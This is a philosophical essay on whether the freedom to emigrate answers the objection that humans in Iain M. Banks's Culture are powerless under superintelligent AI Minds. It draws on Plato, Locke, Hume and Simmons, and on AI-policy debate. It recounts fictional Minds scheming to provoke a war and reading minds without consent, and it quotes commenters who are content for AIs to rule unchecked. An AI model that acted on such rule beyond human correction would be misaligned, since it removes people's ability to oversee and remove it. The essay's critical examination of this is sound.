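# Freedom to leave the Culture as a reply to the objection that its humans are powerless

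## The Culture, the powerlessness objection and the exit reply

The Culture is a fictional interstellar civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Its people live long and comfortable lives in the care of artificial intelligences called Minds, over which they have almost no power. Some readers think this lack of power wrongs them, however good their lives are. A common answer is that anyone who dislikes the arrangement may leave. Whether that answer works depends on what a right to leave can do for people who have little say, which is a question for political philosophy. The novels are a useful test case because the Culture has no poverty and little cruelty.

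### Who runs the Culture

In *A few notes on The Culture*, his guide to the setting, Banks puts the population at thirty trillion, descended from seven or eight humanoid species. Most live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial habitats some three million kilometres across. Many others live on ships, and a few live on planets. People usually live for three and a half to four centuries, and most have glands that release mood-altering drugs at will. There is no money, nobody has to work, and there are no laws. People with bad manners get fewer party invitations. A murderer is offered treatment and followed for life by a "slap-drone", a robot assigned to prevent a second killing.

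A Mind is a superhuman AI that runs a starship or a large habitat. On an Orbital it usually sits at the Hub, a station in the middle of the ring, and manages transport, manufacturing and maintenance. It also routes communications and serves as the general library. The critic Alan Jacobs writes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* that tens of millions of people may live on one ship and tens of billions on one Orbital, and that the Mind monitors all of them to keep them content, though it seems to stop listening when someone asks. According to Banks, AIs rather than humans have designed the Culture's AIs, including its Minds, for virtually all of its history.

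Every citizen of the Culture, human or machine, has one vote, and anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time. If an issue concerns only part of a habitat, the people and machines who can reasonably claim a stake in it decide. Citizens can even vote on war. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight the Idirans, the religious empire at war with the Culture in *Consider Phlebas*. But humans do not control what happens after the vote. A Hub or some other supervisory machine usually carries out the decision and monitors it, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Banks writes that the levers of power are "extremely widely distributed, and very short".

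Aboard a ship there is less to vote on, because the Mind is to the ship what a brain is to a body. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova or more parkland on board. Such a ship doesn't need humans to run it, and he gives them "a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

That remark sounds like a joke, and it concerns ships, where only a minority live. An Orbital's Hub does act on polls, but it also runs the network on which people debate them, and Banks describes no human body that could make it comply with the result. Elsewhere in the same essay, he argues that the planned economies of our own world always lacked the "decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry" in choosing their goals. Participation in the Culture is easy and constant, but hard to call decisive by that standard.

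### Why people are arguing about it now

The Culture has readers outside literary criticism because people who build AI keep citing it. Boucher and McAvan collected the references in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026). Elon Musk has described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described and named his family office Excession, after one of the novels. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after machines match human intelligence in general. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew on *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Mark Zuckerberg chose the same novel for his book club, and Jeff Bezos's Amazon tried to adapt the series for television. The evidence on Sam Altman of OpenAI is weaker, because the article's abstract lists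 him among Banks's declared readers but its body cites only commentators who connect OpenAI's vision with the Culture.

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan think that the novels make rule by superintelligent systems look normal and so give AI companies a flattering vocabulary. They do not claim that the books determine what the companies do, and they are right not to, since a list of favourite novels is poor evidence of anyone's plans for government. In *cultural critique commencing*, which introduced a re-reading of all Banks's science fiction in November 2026, Paul Graham Raven asks why left-wing fans and market-minded technology magnates admire the same society. Starting from Jacobs's essay, Raven answers that the Culture is a liberal utopia rather than an anarchist one, and that both camps are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to believe. If so, it is not very surprising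 that the Culture's defenders appeal to the individual's freedom to leave.

In *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, a newsletter post on AI policy published on 9 June 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's plan for advanced AI addressed only the risk of the wrong humans commanding the machines and did not take seriously the need to keep control in human hands. He called the Culture "a disastrous scenario, although obviously many other scenarios are far worse". In the comments, several readers were baffled by his description of the Culture as disastrous.

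One reader who likes the novels defended the objection, writing that humans in the Culture are pets, perhaps beloved ones, and have no way to hold a Mind accountable, since only other Minds can restrain one. The reader cited *Excession*, in which a group of Minds schemes to start a war with the Affront, a cruel species, as an excuse to conquer and remake them. No human is in a position to stop the scheme. In the same book, a ship called the *Grey Area* breaks one of the Culture's strongest taboos by reading people's minds without their consent, and the other Minds punish it with an obscene nickname.

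A defender of the Minds compared the Culture's humans to an airline passenger, who gladly gives the pilot complete control of the plane. The critic pointed out that a pilot still has to answer to investigators and courts, and in another comment someone asked who would want to be a permanent passenger. A commenter defending the Minds suggested that the whole complaint amounted to "But what if they're not benevolent?" and added in brackets that discontented humans are "of course free to leave The Culture, and some do". People usually make the exit reply this way, as an aside that seems to need no argument.

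### The powerlessness objection

The critic's complaint is as old as the series. In *Consider Phlebas* a man named Horza, who has sided with the Idirans, tells a Culture agent: "You're ruled by your machines." The blogger Boris the Brave made a fuller case in September 2025, in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, an exercise in reading the novels against their obvious sense. On this reading the Minds lavish treats on humans and keep them from any real influence. Comfort does not settle the matter, because comfort is only a foundation. Modern life would look like a utopia to people of the past, and those who live it still want justice and self-determination. Much else in the essay is conjecture, such as the suggestion that the Minds must have altered the population genetically, since so many people behave so much alike. The complaint about influence can do without that. Set out in steps, it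 runs:

1. The Minds can settle any matter that affects the humans of the Culture, including matters on which the humans disagree with them.
2. The humans, singly or together, have no means of checking a Mind, calling it to account or removing it.
3. A ruler whom people can neither check nor remove wrongs those people, however well it treats them.
4. So the Minds wrong the humans of the Culture, however well those humans live.

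The first two premises describe the setting, and Banks's essay largely supports them. The words "or together" matter because a single voter has next to no power, but an electorate can dismiss a government and a workforce can strike. Nothing in Banks's account suggests that thirty trillion humans acting together could dismiss a Mind. This is a reply to one of Mowshowitz's commenters, who argued that most people are "employees" under some set of "employers" wherever they live, and lose nothing if machines replace the human bosses. Another commenter thought that the Culture's humans are more empowered with their AIs than they would be without them. They are in the sense that they can cross the galaxy, change sex and live for centuries, but the objection concerns power over one's rulers, which a person can lack while having all of those abilities.

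The main disagreement is over the moral premise that unchecked rule is wrong in itself, which some readers deny. One of the June commenters values freedom only for what it brings, and would defer to anything that knew better what the commenter wants. Under *the culture novels as a dystopia*, the forum version of Boris the Brave's essay, a reader grants that humanity loses a good deal of power in the Culture but still prefers to live that way. This reader would let the chess program Stockfish choose the moves if their life depended on a game against Garry Kasparov. The example gives a good reason to want expert decisions, but it leaves out that the player has picked the game, knows what counts as winning, and can switch Stockfish off.

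The powerlessness objection is distinct from the worry that the Minds might turn bad, though it is easy to slide from one to the other. The critic in the June exchange did so under pressure, arguing that the loss of control would be permanent while the benevolence might not last. That worry is sensible, and *Excession* gives some grounds for it, but it concerns how likely the Minds are to turn bad. If everyone in the Culture knew for certain that no Mind would ever mistreat anyone, the worry would disappear, but the powerlessness objection would remain because the humans would still have no check on the Minds and no way to remove them.

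The objection is about domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at a day's notice is dominated in this sense, even if he is fond of her and never will. She lives in her home by his favour, and she may notice that she laughs at all his jokes to keep it. Similarly, a Mind that is certain never to interfere still has the power to do so, though someone could argue otherwise, because the certainty is only about what the Mind will choose. People who think domination is wrong object to the power itself.

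A right to leave must do different things to answer the two complaints. To protect people from bad Minds, it must still work after the Minds have turned bad, when they would have most reason to stop anyone leaving. The complaint about domination applies already, while a Mind is behaving perfectly, so the right must change the relationship between that Mind and the people who stay.

### The exit reply

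The exit reply is that the Minds do not wrong the humans, because the humans are free to leave. They may emigrate to another civilisation on terms the Culture partly sets, join a group that has broken away, or stay and refuse the usual enhancements.

The economist Albert Hirschman called the two responses to a failing organisation exit (leaving it) and voice (trying to change it from within). A tenant whose roof leaks uses voice when she complains to the landlord or petitions with her neighbours, and exit when she moves out. The Culture's humans have little voice, so the reply relies almost entirely on exit.

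The value of exit to a tenant depends on where she could go and what it would take to get there. Her *outside option* is the best life she could have after leaving, which here means the best other flat that would take her. Her *exit cost* is what she loses or pays by leaving, whatever the new flat is like, such as the removal van, the forfeited deposit and the neighbour who used to mind her son. Being free to leave helps her little if she can't afford to move or if the best flat she can get is a damp basement. For a citizen of the Culture, the exit cost might include leaving behind friends of two hundred years.

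"They are free to leave" can stand for at least three arguments, and people who use the phrase seldom say which they mean.

According to the consent argument, people who could leave but stay have agreed to the arrangement, and a ruler does not wrong people by ruling with their agreement. Its defenders must show that people choose to stay, rather than staying because they never think about it, and that they know the alternatives and could bear at least one of them. Defenders must also show that agreement can legitimize a power against which there is no recourse, since most people think that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, however freely they agree to it.

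The refuge argument holds that it is enough for people to be free to leave the Minds' rule and live elsewhere, so it needs no agreement from those who stay. It works only if some other place will take them in, offer them a tolerable life, and be outside the Minds' control. Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, supervises people who move to them and keeps the option of interfering, so these emigrants may still be under the Minds' power.

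The restraint argument is that the possibility of departure keeps the Minds from treating people badly, much as the fear of an empty flat gets a landlord to mend the roof. If that is right, the humans do have a check on the Minds, and the objection fails on its facts, whether or not its moral premise is sound. But the Minds would have to lose something they value when people leave, and enough people would have to be able to leave for the loss to matter. A landlord needs the rent, whereas Banks's starships can run without humans aboard, so the loss would have to be of some other kind, perhaps to a Mind's pride or its standing among other Minds.

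The same fact can support one of these arguments and weaken another. If hardly anyone ever leaves, a defender of the consent argument will take this as a sign of contentment, but a defender of the restraint argument has to explain why the Minds would fear something so rare. If life outside is short and poor, people have an obvious reason to stay, so it is hard to tell whether staying shows consent.

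## How people and groups leave the Culture

Banks gives the terms of emigration in a few sentences of his 1994 essay. His fiction shows two people who go to live among other species, several groups that split off from the Culture, and one starship that only pretends to leave. The stories don't always match the essay, which is the better guide to what the Culture generally does. They are more useful for seeing what happens to a particular person.

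Leaving the Culture is less definite than leaving a country, because the Culture has no border. In *Consider Phlebas*, Fal 'Ngeestra, whom the Minds consult for her unusual insight, reflects that the Culture "just fades away at the edges". Norman opens his thesis, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, with the passage and remarks that if someone so sharp can't say who belongs, few can. Banks writes in the essay that a few very old habitats have an uncertain status, as do some of the Rocks, which are hollowed-out asteroids, most of which have engines. He adds that many outsiders speak the Culture's language and some insiders don't. In the novels, people may leave, rejoin, or announce that they are eighty per cent Culture.

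A person can easily stop being a member of the Culture, but this does not change who runs the place where they live. A woman who gives up her citizenship may still depend on a Mind for her air, transport and post, so the powerlessness objection applies to her as much as before.

### The terms of emigration

Banks raises emigration in the part of the essay about law, shortly after murder, while discussing megalomaniacs. The Culture tries to keep power away from those who want it most, so people who crave it find little satisfaction there. Most of them end up playing elaborate games. Whole Orbitals are devoted to these games, and some of the virtual ones are so absorbing that a player can forget there is anything else. A few people refuse the games as well and move to another civilisation that offers the rewards they want.

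Those who renounce the Culture in this way lose access to its technology. This clearly includes ships, drones and medical care, but Banks does not say whether emigrants must also give up the thousands of inherited alterations that nearly everyone in the Culture has in their cells. These alterations include a better immune system, sharper senses, the ability to switch off pain and rather more intelligence than their unaltered ancestors had. If emigrants keep them, a young man who moves to a poor planet may still have three centuries of good health ahead of him, along with some of the Culture's best technology.

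Contact also supervises the newcomer's entry into the chosen civilisation, closely enough to guarantee that he doesn't start with too great an advantage over the original inhabitants. This implies that he may keep some advantage, and Contact decides how much, which must depend on where he goes. A fast-healing body would be unremarkable among people as advanced as the Culture, but might seem miraculous in a town without antiseptics. Knowledge would be harder to limit than equipment. Contact can take away a drone, but the Culture's taboo on entering minds uninvited would presumably stop it from erasing what the emigrant learned at school.

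Banks puts the widest condition in brackets at the end of the sentence, where he says that Contact "retains the option of interfering, if it sees fit". He sets no time limit, lists no grounds and mentions nobody to whom an emigrant could appeal. Supervision of the emigrant's entry presumably stops once he has settled in, but the option to interfere may last for the rest of his life. How far Contact can reach determines whether this option defeats the point of leaving. In the emigrant's favour, Banks mentions no permit, fee or waiting period, and no ban on coming home.

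The conditions exist because someone who landed among Bronze Age farmers with a few Culture machines could make himself their god, and the farmers would have no defence. Contact is also wary of immigration. According to Banks, the Culture doesn't encourage it because it looks too much like disguised colonialism and would drain other societies of their best people. In both cases Contact is protecting the weaker civilisation, which is a respectable motive.

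Banks wrote the terms for leaving the Culture with the worst sort of emigrant in mind, the person who wants to rule others. He calls these leavers "apparently anti-social" and adds that Contact employs a few of them, especially in Special Circumstances, its secret service. He doesn't discuss a person who has no wish to rule anybody and wants to live where people govern themselves. She would presumably leave on the same terms, although the argument for watching her is much weaker.

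Some megalomaniacs would rather have their own starship. Most people in the Culture think this wasteful, and Banks thinks it futile if the owner hopes to set himself up as God on some backward planet. No AI controls the ship, and the owner may fly it anywhere and approach any world he likes. Contact is "equally free" to follow him and do whatever it thinks appropriate to stop him harming the people he meets, though it has far more power than he does.

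The starship owner is the one human in the essay who clearly lives with no Mind in charge of his surroundings. Banks also gives Contact less freedom to interfere with him than with the emigrant. Contact may follow him anywhere, but it acts to prevent things "injurious or unpleasant" to others, whereas for the emigrant the only stated condition is that Contact sees fit. On this wording, Contact would have no grounds to interfere with a hermit who flew from star to star and bothered nobody.

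Machines can leave too. The Culture does not fix an AI's character in advance. In a passage from *The Player of Games* quoted in *Iain M. Banks* (Leach, 2018), the narrator says that individuality requires accepting this unpredictability. A small number of AIs have the same sort of personality problem as the human megalomaniacs. Banks says that they can choose cooperative redesign, a more limited role than they might have had, or "a similarly constrained exile". The drone Mawhrin-Skel in *The Player of Games* is an example of the limited role. Special Circumstances found it unsuitable as an agent, and it stayed in the Culture, very bad-tempered and without its weapons.

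This arrangement is worse for machines than for humans. A human with a lust for power can emigrate or stay at home and be frustrated, but Banks doesn't give a misfit machine the option of staying as it is, with the prospects it had. Exile for an AI is one of several options that somebody else has drawn up, so choosing it is weak evidence of a right to leave.

### Linter and Genar-Hofoen

The fullest account of a departure is in "The State of the Art", a novella from 1989. A Contact ship called the *Arbitrary* is secretly studying Earth in 1977, and its human crew disagree about what they find. Diziet Sma, the narrator, wants the Culture to reveal itself and put things right. Li, a *Star Trek* enthusiast, proposes dropping a tiny black hole into the planet. Dervley Linter wants to stay on Earth. In a set of teaching notes, *Utopias Module Week 12*, Sawyer (2008) uses the story to ask whether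 a citizen of utopia can voluntarily reject it.

When Linter leaves the Culture, he has his body changed to match the locals. Leach notes that the most conspicuous change is the removal of his drug glands. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 4* describes this as part of renouncing the Culture entirely, while Yee (2000), in *The State of the Art*, writes that Linter has his body "crippled". Linter, by contrast, thinks the people of Earth are whole and the people of the Culture have mutilated themselves.

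He argues, in the lines Leach quotes, that humans on Earth are more natural because they live as they have to, whereas people in the Culture live as they want to. Sma answers that Earth's humans are no more natural than the Culture's, just as an amoeba isn't more natural than a human merely "because it's cruder". Leach agrees, arguing that present-day humans are themselves the product of change, so nothing makes the present stage the true one.

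I think most readers would grant that this defeats the appeal to nature, but Linter could drop the word "natural" and keep most of what he cares about. He might just value a life that resists his wishes. But he can't quite have one, because he asked to live under necessity and the starship overhead could have refused, whereas the people around him in 1977 were never given a choice.

In these exchanges Linter objects to the ease of life in the Culture and to what people there have done to their bodies, but he does not complain that the Minds rule him. He is the best-known emigrant in the series, yet his case supports the exit reply less than its defenders might expect. It shows that someone can leave because they object to the comfort, which is a different complaint from powerlessness.

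The *Arbitrary* thought Linter was making a mistake. In the passage Leach quotes, it explains that it did what he asked "when I couldn't reasonably decide he was mad", and it describes the decision as being as close to the Culture's basic principles as it could manage. This is generous, and few human institutions would have behaved as well. Linter could stay because an AI had examined his state of mind and found no sufficient reason to stop him, and Banks mentions no such test of sanity in the essay.

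There was also an argument about Linter's terminal, the small device through which Culture people call for information or help. Linter calls carrying one "just a formality". According to Leach, the ship risked feeling responsible for whatever happened to him if he refused to use it. Linter therefore had to consider the ship's conscience even after giving up his glands.

Muggers kill Linter in New York. In the essay, the standard changes a Culture human expects to be born with include the ability to survive and fully recover from wounds that would kill an unaltered person. Linter would have had a far better chance with the body he grew up in. His death was a practical consequence of giving up Culture technology, which he had done knowingly.

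Sma is not a neutral witness. A Strange Horizons review of the BBC radio version notes her growing anger at Linter's infatuation with Earth. She also loses her own argument about what to do with the planet, because the *Arbitrary* decides to leave it alone and the Culture uses it as a control group to compare with worlds where it has intervened. Yee writes that the ship gets to decide because it is a million times more intelligent and powerful than anything else in the solar system. Linter chose Earth as his refuge, but it remained the place he had chosen only because the ship did not follow Sma's advice or Li's.

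In *Excession* (1996), Byr Genar-Hofoen leaves the Culture to live among the Affront, who torment their subject peoples and their own females and younger males. He is a human who has worked among them for Contact, and he prefers their company to that of people in the Culture. The Minds need him for an errand and reward him with the body of an Affronter, and he goes back to live with his friends.

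His departure fits the essay's terms badly. He does not lose access to the Culture's technology, because the body he leaves in is a remarkable piece of it. But that body is like everyone else's and gives him no advantage over the locals, so the condition about fairness holds. He does not leave because he wants self-government, and he could hardly hope to escape the Minds' interference among the Affront, since a group of Minds has just manoeuvred the Affront into a war.

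Genar-Hofoen's case also shows how permissive the Culture can be about destinations. He becomes a full member of a society built on sadism, and the Minds help him do it, though a cautious guardian would have sent him somewhere less cruel. Their help is evidence against the suspicion that people are free to leave only for destinations the Minds approve of.

His former lover, Dajeil, withdraws in another way. After their affair ended in violence, she suspended her pregnancy and spent forty years in near-solitude aboard a huge ship called the *Sleeper Service*. (Leach puts her in Storage, the Culture's form of suspended animation, but she suspended only the pregnancy.) The ship is an Eccentric, the Culture's term for a Mind that has become slightly odd, and has nominally left the Culture, but it secretly works for Special Circumstances and has been building a hidden war fleet. A passenger who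 boarded to get away from the Culture would have spent those decades in a disguised branch of its secret service. At the end of the book, Dajeil stays aboard, with a Mind still running her house, as the ship sets off for another galaxy, which is about as far from home as anyone in the series gets.

These cases are weak evidence about thirty trillion people. Linter and Genar-Hofoen both worked for Contact, so they already lived beside the civilisations they joined and had ships at hand to alter their bodies. Banks writes that the average citizen rarely meets a Contact ship in person. Others who leave the Culture in the fiction get less help. In the short story "A Gift from the Culture" (1987), a man in self-imposed exile comes under pressure to commit an act of terrorism with a Culture weapon that has reached him. *Inversions* (1998) appears to follow a Culture emigrant on a planet at roughly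 the stage of medieval Europe, where a Special Circumstances agent is apparently also at work.

Banks also allows for departures that hardly resemble emigration. In a list from *Excession* that Leach quotes, a person near the end of a normal lifespan may accept one of the "open but essentially inscrutable" invitations left by certain Elder civilisations, very old societies that have mostly withdrawn from galactic affairs. A few people Sublime, which means leaving the material universe for another kind of existence. Banks told Roberts (2014) that the Culture as a whole has put this off to stay and do some good, and he called Subliming "ultimately" selfish. Both routes seem to take people away from the Minds permanently, but nobody can say beforehand what comes afterwards.

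Storage is a less drastic way to leave. People go to sleep and ask to be woken in a century, or only when something really different is happening. They get away from their own time, but while they sleep they depend on whoever looks after them, which on the *Sleeper Service* is a Mind.

### Refusing enhancement

A person who dislikes what the Culture does to bodies can decline it without leaving. Banks writes, in a passage about funerals and length of life, that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory". This seems true of changes to the body, though not of everything, since a murderer gets a slap-drone whether he wants one or not. Some people prefer to be "human-basic", meaning close to the unaltered form of their species, for aesthetic or philosophical reasons. Others have altered themselves so much that they can no longer interbreed with anybody.

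Virtually everyone in the Culture inherits the alterations, which Banks calls arguably the most reliable sign of Culture status. Most people who decide at thirty that they would rather be human-basic therefore have to undo something their ancestors settled before they were born. For drug glands inside the nervous system, that presumably means surgery, which the Culture's machines would have to perform. Most people could therefore refuse the Culture's medicine only after using it once more.

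People can also refuse some of the Culture's technology without leaving. Roberts asked Banks about Fal 'Ngeestra, who lies in pain for a day after a climbing accident although Culture humans can supposedly turn pain off. Banks replied that not everybody has "the full works" and not everybody uses what they have. He compared switching off pain to ignoring a red warning light in a car, which doesn't mend the engine. People can also leave their glands unused, or do without the recorded copy of the mind from which the Culture can revive the dead. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture calls people who take up dangerous sports without such a copy "disposables".

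These choices have large effects on the person who makes them. A human-basic citizen probably gives up most of the extra centuries of life, falls ill more easily, heals less well and cannot switch off pain. If the complaint against the Culture were that it remakes people without asking them, the freedom to refuse would partly answer it, although people can use that freedom only after they have been changed.

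Refusal does not change how the Culture is governed, however. If a woman on an Orbital has every alteration removed, the Hub still runs everything around her. In a passage of *The Player of Games* quoted by Leach, people have fallen off cliffs and their terminals have relayed the scream in time for the Hub to send a drone to catch them. The Hub would catch this woman too if she had her terminal with her. If she had left it at home in protest, the Hub would not catch her, but it would still run the Orbital.

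She also gains no say in who runs things. The top post on an Orbital rarely falls vacant. Jacobs mentions one case, in *Look to Windward*, where a Mind decides to destroy itself and first makes sure that the Orbital in its care will pass to a successor it has chosen.

Travel in the Culture is free and common, and in peacetime up to a tenth of the population may be in space at any moment. A citizen who finds one Hub overbearing can settle under a more considerate one, keep her friends within reach, and lose only her old view. This is by far the easiest way to leave, and it may be enough for someone with a grievance against one particular Mind, though she will then be in another Mind's care.

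### Breaking away as a group

Whole communities can leave together. Banks thinks they succeed because the nature of space determines what kind of civilisation can flourish there. On a planet, power depends on territory, and a state that wants to crush a rebellious district can besiege it. A ship or space habitat has to be self-sufficient, or very nearly so, to keep its people alive, so it has little to fear from a siege. If it can also move, the state has to find it first.

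The ruler could attack, since habitats are surrounded by vacuum and everyone aboard depends on complicated machinery. But an attack may well destroy the habitat, leaving it of no economic use to anyone. The ruler might accept that loss to frighten others. Banks replies that, except under the most dedicated repression, killing a hundred rebels leaves two or three hundred in their place. He admits that rulers can win such contests and assumes that they often have. But he thinks the odds favour the rebels over time, because they need to succeed only once, however many times they are put down.

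On this theory, the Culture is a successful breakaway. About nine thousand years before the stories, ships and habitats from several humanoid species formed a loose federation because they needed one another's support to stay independent of the nation-states and commercial powers they had come from. Banks expected such communities to be close-knit inside and casual towards their neighbours, which he summed up as "socialism within, anarchy without". A society with that history would look foolish if it refused to let others secede.

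This argument plausibly explains how people escape from states and companies, but it fits the Minds less well. States and companies refrain from attacking a habitat partly because a wrecked one earns them nothing, whereas the Culture has no money or shortages and doesn't need a habitat's economic contribution. If the Minds let a habitat go, it is more likely because they think it right, which may be an excellent reason but has nothing to do with the nature of space.

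The larger problem is that Banks's argument gives independence to ships, and in the Culture a ship is a Mind. The people aboard can leave the Culture if their ship is willing to go, but they can only become free of the ship by getting off. They have no territory of their own, and the Mind controls the hull, the engines and the air, so only the Mind has the advantages of self-sufficiency.

In principle, a group of humans could leave together and live without Minds. The megalomaniac's private starship shows that vessels without AIs exist, and nothing Banks writes rules out a thousand peaceable people collecting a few dozen of them. He also writes that an Orbital's controlling AI is "often" a Mind, which implies that lesser machines run the rest. But the breakaway groups he describes left over war, exploration, or how seriously to take life, and none was founded to get away from the Minds.

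The largest group to leave is the Peace Faction, the minority that declared itself neutral when the vote on the Idiran War went against it. Some rejoined after the war, but many stayed out because the majority would not renounce the future use of force. Banks describes what remains as "millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals, whole systems". He gives no population, but if just two hundred of those Orbitals held ten billion people each, they would hold two trillion in total, a fifteenth as many as the Culture.

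Going to war is about the gravest thing a society can do, and a very large number of people kept out of one by voting. They took their homes, neighbours and technology with them, which no emigrant can do. But each ship and habitat voted as a unit, so an individual pacifist whose Orbital chose war had to move to a neutral one or put up with it.

Neither outcome got anyone away from the Minds. According to Banks, every Culture craft larger than an interplanetary one is sentient, so a faction with millions of ships includes many Minds, and its Orbitals have Hubs like any others. A pacifist who left the Culture on principle still lived under the same Hub, which had also voted.

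The Zetetic Elench left because they prefer to let what they meet change them, whereas the Culture likes to improve the civilisations it meets. In *Excession*, when a mysterious object older than the universe appears, the Elench send their own ships to make contact with it. SciFi Mind's *Excession by Iain M. Banks* treats them simply as a separate civilisation. That is right politically, but Minds run the Elench ships as they run the Culture's.

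It is harder to be definite about the AhForgetIt Tendency. Its name suggests that its members grew tired of the Culture's good works and wanted to be left to enjoy themselves. Together with the Peace Faction, the Elench and others, it belongs to the Ulterior, the collective name for groups that are no longer quite Culture. "Ulterior" is also a recognised class of Mind, alongside the Eccentrics and the Absconders, who have left altogether. The Tendency is therefore likely to have Minds too, though this is an inference.

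The table below compares the ways to leave the Culture. Its last column covers daily life, not what the Minds could do if they chose to intervene.

| Way out | What the leaver keeps | What the leaver loses | Still lives under Minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emigrating to another civilisation | Choice of destination; perhaps an altered body; apparently the chance to return | Culture technology and any great advantage over the locals | Usually not, but Contact supervises arrival and may interfere later |
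| Flying a private starship | The ship and the freedom to steer it | A Mind's help and protection | No, but Contact may follow |
| Constrained exile, for a misfit AI | The character it already has | Its place in the Culture, and probably access to Culture technology | Usually not, but probably on the emigrant's conditions |
| Refusing enhancement | Home, friends, vote and every public service | Whatever the alterations gave, probably including long life | Yes |
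| Moving to another ship or habitat | Everything except the old surroundings | Very little | Usually yes, under a different Mind |
| Seceding with a ship or habitat | Home, neighbours, body and technology | A part in the Culture's common decisions | Yes in the Peace Faction and the Elench; probably in the AhForgetIt Tendency |
| Going into Storage | The chance to wake in another age | The time in between, and the people who die in it | Yes aboard the *Sleeper Service* |
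| Joining an Elder civilisation or Subliming | Unknown | Everything familiar | Apparently not |

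## Whether staying amounts to consent

Most people in the Culture use none of these ways out. According to the consent argument, they have agreed to the Minds' rule by staying. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether people consent to a government by remaining where it rules, and few now think they do. But those philosophers were mostly thinking of countries that people could not easily afford to leave. Leaving the Culture is free, and people have centuries to decide, so the argument is stronger there than on Earth.

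### Athens, the guest and the sleeping passenger

In Plato's *Crito*, a friend urges Socrates to escape from prison before his execution. Socrates refuses, and explains why by imagining the reply of the Laws of Athens. They say that any Athenian who has come of age and dislikes the city may take his goods and go wherever he likes. A man who has seen how Athens runs its courts and public business and still remains "has entered into an implied contract" to do as they command. They add that Socrates had seventy years to reconsider and often praised the governments of Sparta and Crete, yet left Athens only for military service and one trip to the Isthmian Games.

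Someone in the Culture has three or four centuries to reconsider, but she would lose its technology by leaving, whereas Athenian emigrants kept their property. A larger difference is that the Laws offer Socrates a choice between obeying them and convincing them that they are wrong, and an Athenian who convinced enough of his fellow citizens could change the law. A Hub may well listen better than an Athenian jury, but a woman who wins over her whole Orbital still needs the Hub to act on the result. Socrates had some share of power in Athens, so even if he consented by staying, he did not consent to the sort of rule that the powerlessness objection is about.

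The Laws also remind Socrates that they brought him up and educated him, and conclude that he is their child and slave. The Minds could claim something similar about most of the humans in their care. But this is an argument from gratitude, and it would apply equally to a man Athens had never allowed to leave.

John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that only a person's own consent can subject him to a government. Since few people ever promise to obey one, he relied on tacit consent, which he thought a man gives even by owning land, taking a lodging for a week, or travelling freely on the highway. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons reports Hanna Pitkin's complaint that on this view people consent to the worst tyranny just by living under it. If consent is this easy to give, the Minds deserve little credit for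 having the consent of the Culture's humans.

Locke himself thought that tacit consent had rather limited effects. It obliges a person only while he enjoys the land or the lodging, and it doesn't make him a member of the society. Locke compares such a resident to a guest who stays with a family for a time and follows the rules of the house. Only an express promise makes someone a member, and it binds him for life. Nobody in Banks's essay makes such a promise, so most of the Culture's humans would count as guests, a word Banks also uses for people aboard a ship. A guest ought to respect the house, but his staying there doesn't show that he wants his hosts to run his life.

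David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that a poor peasant has a free choice to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish" to get away. Hume thought that such a man does not freely consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard.

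Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought governments hardly ever have it. People can consent by staying only if they believe they have a choice, and in his day most people believed they owed allegiance from birth. The Culture does much better here, since its people know they may leave.

His best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and its laws. The Culture has a few such people. Banks writes that individuals, groups and even whole lesser civilisations occasionally join, if there seems to be a particularly good reason and Contact doesn't expect to upset anyone nearby. An adult who has studied the Minds from outside and asks to live under them has agreed to their rule about as clearly as anyone can, but most of the Culture's thirty trillion people started life there.

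### When silence counts as agreement

Silence can be a valid way of agreeing. In an example from Simmons, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. By staying silent, the members give him a right to move the meeting and take on an obligation to attend. The Culture has no laws, so its defenders need to show only that people's silence gives the Minds a right to run things, not that it obliges anyone to obey.

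Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. There is a definite period for objections, and the person knows how to make one.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person who objects.

People in the Culture have no clear occasion to consent to the Minds. Banks says they usually choose a name for themselves in their teens, but he never describes anyone asking them whether they accept the way they live. If a woman of ninety has never considered the matter, her silence is not an answer, because nobody has asked her.

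The Culture also sets no deadline for objections, since people may object or leave whenever they like. This is generous, but it makes silence hard to interpret. The board's silence can be taken as consent because the chairman has asked for objections and is about to close the meeting. If a person can object on any day for four hundred years, their silence on one day does not amount to consent.

A citizen can denounce her Hub on the information network and face at most a few sarcastic replies. Under the consent argument, though, she would still count as having agreed because she stayed, so only leaving would count as an objection. Simmons considers a board whose members can dissent only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits, and he holds that their silence is no sign of consent. The Culture's arrangement seems similar. Leaving is simple as far as the essay shows, though Linter's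 ship first had to decide that he wasn't mad.

The harm done by leaving varies greatly. Simmons would not excuse a board member who kept quiet for fear of losing his lift to the station. But he points out that most people treasure home, family and friends above all, and that these "cannot simply be packed on the boat with one's books and television set". He concludes that emigration may well be a disaster for most people, "if only a small one". In the Culture, though, a whole habitat can secede together, and Banks mentions nothing to stop friends from visiting an emigrant.

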